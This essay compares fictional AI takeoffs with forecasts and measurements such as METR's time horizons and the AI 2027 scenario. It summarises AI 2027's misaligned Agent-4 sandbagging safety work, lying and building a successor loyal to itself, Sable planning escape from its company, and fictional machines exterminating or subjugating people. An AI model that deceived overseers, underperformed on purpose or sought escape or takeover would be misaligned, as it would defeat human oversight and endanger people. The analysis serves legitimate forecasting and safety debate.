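| Date in the story | System | Ability | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
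| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well but needs careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost as good as the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Better than the best human coders | 4, rising to 10 in June |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Better than any human at AI research | 50 |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | Vastly better than any human at AI research | Not stated |
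| December 2027 | Agent-5 | Superintelligent | Not stated |

The multiplier applies only to progress from better algorithms, which the authors think is about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which AI doesn't speed up in 2027, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

Even these figures allow for large bottlenecks. OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders running at 30 times normal speed, but they only quadruple the pace of research because coding is just one part of it. The 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run at about 50 times human speed and spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Williams's Prime Intellect overcomes this kind of obstacle by discovering new physics, but OpenBrain's AIs make no such discovery.

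AI 2027 estimates the length of each stage by taking the time human researchers would need and dividing it by the speed-up from AI. With a multiplier of 25, for example, ten years of human research would take less than five months. The gaps between the main milestones shrink from five months to three and then to one, so the passage from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes nine months, an intermediate takeoff. According to AI 2027, progress that year could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower. That gives a range from about eight weeks to nearly four years, so even the fast case is far slower than Vinge's 100 hours.

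A high multiplier doesn't guarantee endless growth either. If human researchers would run out of useful improvements after five to ten years, AIs with a multiplier of 100 would run out in about 18 to 37 days. This is the same possibility as Chalmers's series of shrinking gains.

### One vote and two endings

OpenBrain tries to train each AI to follow a written list of goals and rules called the Spec, but this fails with Agent-4. The training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and the company can check the AI's honesty only where it already knows how to find the right answer. Agent-4 comes to want to continue its research and gain influence, and it plans to build a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of the company.

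Researchers find signs of this in September 2027. Agent-4's work on some safety problems improves when the researchers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using part of its intelligence to do the work badly. The evidence is not conclusive. DeepCent, a Chinese company that has been using a stolen copy of Agent-2, is only two months behind. After a whistleblower tells the *New York Times*, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

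In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins the government's trust by giving excellent advice. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI replaces them both. People get cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income. In mid-2030, the new AI kills almost everyone within hours because people are in the way of its factories. For more than two years after superintelligence arrives, most people would have good reason to think things had turned out well.

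In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers cut Agent-4's copies off from one another and question them separately. The copies can't keep their lies consistent, so OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a less capable AI that has to reason in readable English. It uses that AI to develop a trustworthy one, then repeats the process with more powerful systems. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028. Humans survive, end poverty and settle the solar system, but the committee controls the AIs, and *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee ever gives up that power.

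The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months. The different outcome depends less on the extra time than on how researchers use it. They have a few months to solve a problem that would take hundreds of top human researchers many years without AI. The authors concede that this ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions. They call it their best guess at how people might muddle through, and don't recommend it as a plan.

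AI 2027 also faces Vinge's problem of writing about minds more intelligent than the writer's own, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It handles this by having Agent-5 win through ordinary office politics and lobbying, and says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at these than a typical corporate lobbyist. This makes the takeover easier to believe, although a real superintelligence might have better methods that nobody has thought of.

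### How the forecast has fared

It is still too early to check most of *AI 2027*, but Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, graded the early part in February 2026. They concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. At that rate, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 would become 32, and the 32 months from publication to December 2027 would become 49. The events the story places in its decisive year, 2027, would then run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029.

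The percentage depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combine the predictions. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 percent, while weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, and they didn't want that category to dominate the result. Their reason is sensible, and they deserve credit for choosing a method that lowered their own score, but an independent grader would be more convincing.

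The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found that some of its predictions were clearly too high and others too low. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The story gives OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the leading American companies were within about two months of one another. This difference matters because a company with several close rivals would find it much harder to slow down alone.

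By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. They considered "Coding Automation", the title of the story's section for early 2026, very accurate. The next section, "China Wakes Up", was much less accurate. In it, China's leadership merges the country's AI research into one national effort, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found no sign that this had happened. The prediction that China would be about six months behind still looked roughly right, so the story's predictions seem to have been more accurate about technology than about politics.

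The authors' own forecasts moved a long way during this period:

| Forecast made in | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Medians from 2028 to 2035, with 2027 as the most likely single year |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |

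Kokotajlo and colleagues first put the medians in a footnote, then added them to the foreword after publication. In the later forecasts, an automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecast dates became earlier in April partly because new models could complete longer coding tasks and partly because Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how long those tasks had to be. Because the revision combines a measurement with a judgment, it doesn't show how much progress alone moved the dates.

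The November revision came after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the part of this speed-up due to AI put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In the two earlier gradings, the research speed-up had been one of the measures furthest behind. The estimate is imprecise, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Still, the scenario's central idea, that AI would be noticeably speeding up AI research by the end of 2026, has held up much better than its account of Chinese politics.

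### *AI 2040: Plan A*

In July 2026 the same group, AI Futures Project, published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, this time describing what it wanted to happen. *AI 2040* calls Plan A a recommendation that is "plausible enough to aim for". In Plan A, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it until 2040. The date gap between publication and superintelligence is therefore 14 years, compared with two for the race ending of *AI 2027*. The gap is longer because of this political delay, not because the group had concluded that superintelligence was harder to build.

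The two governments agree to forbid runaway intelligence explosions and to check each other's compliance. The authors want all the major powers to join. Companies in several countries continue to improve their AIs, slowly and under supervision. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

A similar negotiation fails in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where American and Chinese diplomats consider a treaty in December 2027. Inspectors could confirm that AI chips are switched off, or special hardware could report what the chips are doing. Either side might hide some computers, but a secret site with 5 percent of the original computing power could do research only about 5 percent as fast, so a little cheating would not matter much at first. The diplomats still reach no agreement, because neither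 government trusts the other or wants to be seen giving in. Plan A, written later by the same authors, requires both governments to overcome this distrust.

A negotiated agreement may still be more realistic than it sounds. In *AI 2027*, diplomats begin talks after the United States and China both have AIs that can do nearly all AI research, when a few weeks' delay could decide who wins. Governments that negotiated earlier would have less to lose by waiting and more time to test the inspections. It is unclear whether they would negotiate without first being badly frightened.

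Life would still change quickly during the delay. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) introduction to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describes an economy that roughly doubles every year and a mid-2030s America where only 8 percent of people do paid work. Five years of such growth under Plan A would make the economy about 32 times as large. At the present rate, with the economy doubling about every twenty years, that would take about a century.

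People spend the decade working out how to make AI safe, spreading its power widely and keeping the changes reversible. This avoids the problem in Stross's *Accelerando*, where a long takeoff gives people plenty of time but no way to use it. However, if almost nobody has a job, most people depend on whoever distributes the income from machines, so paying everyone would not be enough to spread power widely. People would also need to keep their political power, because they would have lost their bargaining power as workers.

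### Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tell a much darker story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company runs a new AI called Sable overnight on difficult mathematics problems, using an enormous amount of computing power. During the run, Sable begins to plan its escape from the company's control.

Sable doesn't become superintelligent that night, though the book's title might suggest a hard takeoff. It spends much longer gathering resources and making people depend on AI. It is wary of making itself more intelligent because it can't be sure the improved version would want the same things. Agent-4 has the same worry in *AI 2027* and solves the problem within about a month. Sable reaches superintelligence only near the end of the story, and then everyone dies.

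Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow the route in their story. They think the details are very hard to predict, but that the ending is easy to predict if someone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. They use the story to show that at least one route to that ending exists, and rely on the rest of the book to persuade readers that nearly all the others lead there too.

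### Why detail makes a story seem likelier

A long chain of plausible events can be quite unlikely. Suppose a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. For the whole story to have a 50 percent chance, each step would need a probability of about 89 percent. A reader who finds every chapter convincing may easily think the whole story is about as likely as a typical chapter.

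Experts make this mistake too. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group at a forecasting conference to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. Another group estimated the chance of both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Both events together can't be more likely than the break alone, but the second group's estimates were about three times as high. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

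*AI 2027* has many more than six steps, and the chance that they all happen as described is close to zero. The team that wrote it accepts this. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis can be valuable even if it is unlikely. The team tried to make the scenario as plausible as possible at the level of detail they chose.

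An unlikely story can still have a likely ending. If the six-step story has a 26 percent chance of coming true, and the same ending happens by some other route half the time when it doesn't, the ending has a chance of about 63 percent. The other routes account for 37 points of that, more than the story does, and the story provides no evidence for them. Someone has to argue for them separately, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in the rest of their book. Lifland and his co-authors seem less certain that the ending is fixed, since in their story it depends on which side gets six votes.

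Critics can therefore test a step by asking what would change if it went differently. If Chinese spies had failed to steal Agent-2, OpenBrain would have been under less pressure to hurry, but its AIs would still have sped up its research. Including the theft makes the story less likely without making superintelligence in 2027 much less likely. The assumption that Agent-3 stops reasoning in text that people can read deserves far more attention than the theft. The authors say that if the AIs that automate research still thought mostly in honest English, bad goals would be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

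### Why forecasters write scenarios anyway

Kokotajlo's first reason for writing scenarios, in 2021, was that trying to describe an idea concretely can show that it is more or less plausible than it seemed. He also thought stories were a neglected addition to serious discussion of AI, which mostly used abstractions such as economic growth rates. AI Impacts hoped that its vignettes would reveal recurring themes and make people's ideas about the future less biased. *AI 2027* tested its ideas in about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies. Its authors believe that having to be specific taught them a great deal about strategy.

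They also wanted to be open to correction, so they offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. They hoped critics would publish their own predictions so that everyone could later see who had been right. Kokotajlo now measures progress against the scenario. If events are happening in roughly the predicted order but at 75 percent of the speed, he moves his expected dates accordingly. This works only while the order holds, because if AI progress took a completely different course, there would be no sensible way to say how far through the scenario it was.

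The third purpose is to persuade, which is harder to reconcile with the other two. Rodriguez and Cox write that millions of people read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance. Few of them can have read the technical forecasts as well, and the vividness that attracted them also makes a detailed story seem more likely than it is. Plan A avoids part of this problem because it doesn't claim to be a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a "wish list" and a positive vision. But it has to reach the people who could carry it out, and a commenter on an EA Forum thread about *AI 2040* doubted that politicians would have any patience for some of its stranger ideas.

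*AI 2027* ends by asking more optimistic people, and Anthropic and OpenAI in particular, to write a ten-page scenario of how they expect to succeed. The request seems fair, because a company that plans to build superintelligence must believe that some series of events ends well. Writing it down would let other people look for the weakest step.

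## How fictional speeds compare with research on AI progress

Williams's Prime Intellect takes 20 minutes to build a more powerful version of itself, while each of Asimov's later computers takes a million years or more to do the same. Both are recursive self-improvement, so the length of a takeoff also depends on how long the first round takes and whether later rounds get shorter or longer.

### Ten doublings at three speeds

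Suppose that each round doubles a machine's capability and that the first round takes one year. Ten rounds make the machine 1,024 times as capable, but the total time varies enormously:

| Each later round takes | Time for ten rounds | Value of k |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the one before | Just under 2 years | 2 |
| The same time | 10 years | 1 |
| 1.5 times as long as the one before | About 113 years | About 0.4 |

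The last column refers to the growth equation dI/dt = cI^k, where I is capability, dI/dt is its growth rate, and c sets the overall pace. The exponent k measures how strongly greater capability speeds up further growth. Each doubling of capability takes 2^(1−k) times as long as the one before.

If k is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation gives infinite capability on a definite date, which in the first row is two years after the start. Yudkowsky's 1996 estimate had this form. If k equals 1, growth is exponential, like Skynet's "geometric rate" of learning. If k is between 0 and 1, the machine keeps getting better at improving itself, but the difficulty grows faster than its ability, so each doubling takes longer than the last. The machine in the last row never stops improving, but the person who switched it on would die before the tenth round.

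The length of the first round matters just as much. If it were a day instead of a year, the three totals would be two, ten and 113 days. The last is an intermediate takeoff, even though every round is slower than the one before.

The starting point also matters. In the first row, if the machine reaches human level after three rounds, the other seven take only about three months and increase its capability 128-fold, past the hundredfold threshold Chalmers suggested for superintelligence. A two-year process can therefore contain an intermediate takeoff.

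All this assumes that capability can double. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no good scale for it exists, because one more point on a test doesn't always represent the same improvement, whereas one more degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. The value of k depends on the scale. A machine's speed may grow exponentially, doubling every year, while its exam score rises only from 98 to 99 percent. The equation is useful for working out what an assumption implies, but not for predicting a date.

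### What experts expected after human-level machines

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of people in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of the roughly 550 people they invited, 170 responded. They defined high-level machine intelligence loosely, as a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked how likely it was that a machine greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within two years, and within thirty.

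The median answers gave a 10 percent chance that takeoff would finish within two years and a 75 percent chance that it would finish within thirty. Two years is long enough for any hard or intermediate takeoff and for the shortest soft ones, so the typical respondent thought a fast takeoff unlikely.

The four groups disagreed a good deal about the longer period. People from conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median of 90 percent, while the most-cited AI researchers gave 50 percent. The conference group supplied 72 of the 170 responses, which helps explain why the overall median is higher than those of the other three groups. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) likewise suggests that the surveys Bostrom relied on may have included too many people who already believed in the Singularity.

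Newer surveys often ask when human-level AI will arrive but not what happens next. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of April and May 2026, for example, asked about AGI but not about the step from there to superintelligence. A Metaculus question by the user casens, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asks how long after a "weakly general" AI the first superintelligence will arrive. In November 2024 the median forecast was 42 months, with about a 2 percent chance of less than a day and an 11 percent chance of more than fifty years.

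By October 2025 the median had fallen to 33 months, with the middle half of the probability between about 9 months and 11 years. Forecasters answering Barnett (2020), *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, expected a superintelligent "oracle" sooner, after 22 months. By 2026 the median for superintelligence had fallen further, to about 28 months. These periods probably overstate the length of the takeoff, because a weakly general AI can be well below human level in many fields. Even so, the median forecast is a soft takeoff, and an intermediate one is well within the range.

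Nobody has a track record of forecasting takeoffs, but forecasters have mostly underestimated ordinary AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence imply. The panel's record on nearer questions makes this less reassuring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert in late 2025 expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, although this meant solving only five of the fifteen problems.

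### What METR measured

The best-known measure of the current pace is METR's "time horizon". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

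METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group calculates it:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Their times show how long each task takes a human.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks several times each.
3. A curve fitted to the results shows how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for humans.
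4. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to do it, not by how long the AI can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

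A time horizon is also a poor measure of general intelligence, so a tenfold longer horizon on software tasks doesn't mean an AI is ten times as intelligent. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people timed on these tasks know little about the project beforehand, so they resemble new hires more than experienced employees. Most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and results that are hard to score. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

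AI models have done poorly on some tests of judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests are small, but they bear directly on how soon machines could take over AI research, because designing good experiments is a large part of that work.

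Data from inside AI companies supports the same conclusion. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of METR's horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work, using a stricter standard of 80 percent success. The METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the horizon for real work also grew tenfold a year, it would reach those estimates in about a year and a half. But Naam found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR-based estimates, so the gap was widening.

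METR's other November finding is closer to recursive self-improvement. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the important qualifier "well-specified".

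The estimate is based on a combined benchmark score that has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data produce figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

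*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Still, METR had unusual access to Anthropic, a leading developer, and concluded that AI was probably already speeding up AI research a great deal, which is the first part of Good's argument.

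Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar pattern in public data. Progress had sped up on three measures, all heavily weighted towards programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately trained their models in these subjects, where a computer can check the answers, so progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

Growth can speed up once without continuing to accelerate. When METR introduced time horizons in March 2025, it fitted several curves to the results since 2019. An exponential curve (k = 1) fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which approaches infinity at a definite date. The doubling time was then about seven months. It has since roughly halved, which could be the start of a hyperbolic curve or a one-time shift to a steeper exponential. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, favored the second explanation and predicted that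 growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a training method, used a sizable share of computing power. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

### The case for slower effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organizations change slowly, and that this will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the technology will.

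Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks, so a backlog of good candidates would build up. The researchers don't treat this backlog as permanent, and want to know whether simulations could replace some tests and whether regulators could work differently. Their position therefore allows for large changes, but these depend on human decisions.

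Two of the three, Narayanan and Kapoor, had made an earlier version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They called AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, rather than treating it as a separate species. Electricity transformed daily life, but only after people had rewired factories to use it.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that the usual evidence for recursive self-improvement is good enough. Most evaluations test tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended work. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models. Results like this can go out of date in months.

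The argument that institutions would slow a superintelligence is strongest for benefits that need cooperation. A new medicine helps nobody until people make it, test it and agree to take it. The argument is weaker for harm, which a machine may be able to cause without working through institutions. Skynet can attack without approval because its operators have already given it control of the missiles, and Prime Intellect can change matter directly. A superintelligence that controlled its own factories could also avoid many human delays, though it would first have to build the factories.

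Sarma and colleagues distinguish disagreements about the speed of takeoff, or how fast AI capabilities grow, from disagreements about the speed of AI's effects, or how fast society changes. A story could be right about one and wrong about the other. *Accelerando* shows some of the tension between the two in its early chapters, where software changes much faster than Manfred Macx's tax problem.

### The case for a fast takeoff

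Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives the clearest recent argument that AI progress might speed up by itself. He distinguishes two conclusions that people could draw from METR's assessment. He finds strong evidence for the first, that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, and moderate evidence for the second, that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence.

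He breaks the feedback loop into three links:

1. A more capable AI does more research work.
2. More research work increases the total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments prevents it.
3. More research effort produces a more capable AI.

If the three links together are strong enough (k above 1), each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even with a fixed amount of computing power. If any link is weak enough, progress may still be fast, but it won't keep accelerating without more hardware.

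Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate gain in capability seems to have produced a large gain in useful research work. He thinks the third is slightly stronger than he used to believe. The second is the hardest to judge, but the twofold acceleration at Anthropic is good evidence against the strict version of some economists' view that the slowest-growing input sets the pace of research. If that version were right, extra AI workers should have made little difference, because Anthropic's computing power wasn't growing any faster than before.

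Computing power could still run short a little later, as Davidson points out. Suppose a research project involves six months of thinking and six months of waiting for experiments. Researchers who thought twice as fast would finish in nine months, and researchers who thought infinitely fast would finish in six. A company could therefore double its pace and then find that it can't go any faster. Better researchers may raise this limit by finding ways to learn more from each experiment, but they may not find them fast enough.

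Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is much more confident of a fast change. He stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's finding is important because its staff looked for bottlenecks with access to internal data. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't tell which ones METR considered or how closely it examined them. Even if AI takes over AI research in 2027, the takeoff that begins then could last for years.

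Davidson is right to conclude that it "could go either way". He adds that fully automated research would make AI progress two to three times faster even if progress didn't keep accelerating, a pace he thinks is already more than people can handle.

### Hard, intermediate and soft takeoffs

The fictional takeoffs are easier to compare with these measurements if they all cover the same distance. Suppose that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take ten years of research at the pace of 2024 and 2025. The required speed-up is then ten years divided by the length of the takeoff:

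| Takeoff | Length | Average speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, at METR's estimate for Anthropic | 5 years | 2 |
| Soft, at the top of Davidson's range without further acceleration | 3 years and 4 months | 3 |
| Intermediate, as in *AI 2027* | 9 months | About 13 |
| Intermediate, as in *Terminator 2* | 25 days | About 146 |
| Hard, at Vinge's limit | 100 hours | About 877 |

The ten years are an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. If superintelligence took only one year of research, a speed-up of 2 would produce an intermediate takeoff of six months, and a hard takeoff would need a speed-up of about 88. If it took a hundred years of research, the takeoff would last seven and a half years even with the speed-up in *AI 2027*.

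A hard takeoff has the least support. It would require a speed-up far greater than any METR has measured, and almost all the remaining work would have to be thinking rather than running experiments. An experiment that takes a week can't fit into 100 hours, however intelligent the researcher is. A single discovery could still make most experiments unnecessary, or a much more capable machine could exist before anyone tested it properly. The measurements don't exclude either possibility, because they all come from a period when people still directed the research.

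The evidence doesn't clearly favor soft over intermediate takeoffs. A twofold or threefold speed-up suggests a takeoff lasting years, as does the median forecast on Metaculus. But the horizons are lengthening faster than they used to, and *AI 2027*'s thirteenfold speed-up no longer looks absurd as an average over a period when machines do all the research. A much slower takeoff, such as the decades-long one in *Accelerando*, would require either a very long distance from human level to superintelligence or much slower progress than today's. Political decisions could slow progress that much, as they do in Plan A.

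### Inventors, awakenings and rival firms

Lone inventors fit the evidence worst of all the features of these stories. The acceleration METR measured happened in a large company with enormous computing resources. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, says AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public has. In "Blood Music", Vergil Ulam can carry his discovery out of the building in his own veins, but a researcher who left an AI company with a copy of its best model would still lack the computers to improve it quickly.

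Very small teams are more plausible. In the Forecasting Research Institute's late-2025 survey, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would have reported valuations of $10 billion or more. The staff of such a company could look a lot like the small casts of fiction. But the company would probably rent its AI and computers from a larger one, which could cut off its access.

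Sudden awakenings also look less likely than gradual ones. Time horizons have lengthened over several years and across many models, with no single jump from incapable to fully capable. Abilities are also uneven, so a machine may be far better than people at mathematics but still worse at judging an argument. Historians may later choose a date for the arrival of superintelligence, but there may be no single moment comparable to 2:14 a.m. in *Terminator 2*, when Skynet becomes self-aware.

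People outside the laboratory could still experience the change as sudden. Mowshowitz explains that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have seen steady progress except for a single jump when the Mythos model appeared. The company's unreleased models show that progress had become faster. Researchers in a secret laboratory like the one in *Red Heart* could watch a machine improve for two years and then surprise everyone else in an afternoon. Such secrecy is a more realistic source of surprise than a program that wakes up by itself.

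Stories in which many firms advance together, such as *Accelerando*, match the present industry well, but whether that lasts depends on k. If two companies follow the same path two months apart and capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 12 percent more capable. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader is about 86 times as capable as its rival when it finishes its tenth doubling, even though the rival is still only two months behind. A story that starts with many competing firms can therefore end with one dominant machine without any firm making a secret breakthrough.

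The rival might avoid this by stealing or copying the leader's work, as DeepCent does in *AI 2027*, or a government might force the leader to wait. Both take time, and in the accelerating case the leader's last five doublings take only about three weeks. Fast-takeoff stories are right to give competitors little room at the end. They are less convincing when they omit competitors at the beginning, because the measurements so far come from an industry where several companies have been improving their models at once.

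## What happens to humans at the end of the story

A machine that has surpassed all its rivals could do almost anything with humans. It might exterminate them, rule them or leave, but in many films humans defeat it. Each of the works below shows one of these endings.

| Ending | Work | Are the machines superintelligent? | Humans at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extermination | *R.U.R.*, play by Karel Čapek (1920) | No | One man is alive |
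| Subjection | *The Matrix*, film by the Wachowskis (1999) | Doubtful | Most live in a simulation without knowing it |
| Departure | *Her*, film by Spike Jonze (2013) | Yes, by the end | Alive and free, but abandoned |
| Defeat of the machines | *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, film by Christopher McQuarrie (2025) | Doubtful | Alive and back in charge |

The only clearly superintelligent machines here are the ones in *Her*, which never attack anybody.

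### *R.U.R.*

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labor. In the play, a company called Rossum's Universal Robots makes workers from artificial flesh. Its director says they have perfect memories but never think of anything new. They soon do most of the world's work, and governments arm them as soldiers. People have little left to do and stop having children. The robots eventually revolt and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

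The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* win because there are so many of them and people have already given them the jobs and the weapons, not because they outwit anyone. They wear out within a few decades and can't reproduce, yet they kill the scientists who might have known how to make more, a mistake that a superintelligence would presumably avoid. The director's wife has already burned the only written instructions. The robots beg Alquist to rediscover the secret, but he can't because he isn't a scientist.

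Samuel Butler's complacent Erewhonians expected machines to treat people well because machines would need people in order to reproduce. Čapek's robots also need people for this, but kill them before realizing it. At the end of the play, two robots fall in love and Alquist sends them into the world as a new Adam and Eve, which offers some hope, but only for robots.

### *The Matrix*

In *The Matrix*, people lost a war against intelligent machines long before the story begins. They had darkened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, so the machines now grow people in pods and use their bodies for energy. A simulation of 1999 keeps their minds occupied. By the end of the film, the hero, Neo, can beat the machines' agents inside the simulation, but the machines still control the world outside it.

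*The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) interprets the simulation as a bureaucracy. The machines write the rules, people follow them much as programs would, and the system can even absorb criticism of itself. This is a good description of what people in the film lose when they are subjected to the machines. Most of them are at least as comfortable as people were in 1999, but they have no say in how they live and don't know that they have lost it.

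The Matrix gives a weak explanation for why the machines keep people alive, which is that they use them as a source of power. A resting human body gives off about 100 watts, and all of that energy comes from food, so the machines would get more power by burning the food. The rebel leader Morpheus says the machines also have a form of fusion, which makes the people even less useful. The machines would need a better reason to keep billions of people in subjection, because ruling them takes continual effort.

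*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes two sources of human influence over an AI, the resources people supply and the losses they can cause. Neither requires explicit negotiation. In *The Matrix*, people supply energy, and they once caused losses without meaning to. An agent explains that the first simulation was a perfect world, but human minds rejected it and whole "crops" of people died. The machines had to design a less pleasant simulation, but people did not have enough influence to escape it.

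If the machines stop needing people, subjection can turn into extermination. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which a group of AIs that run companies comes to rule the world. The AIs keep the surviving humans entertained while secretly building enough robots to run the economy without people, then harvest living things, including people, as fuel and building material. If the story ended a few years earlier, it would seem to be about comfortable subjection. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* may end at such a point, since Colossus says its need for people could change.

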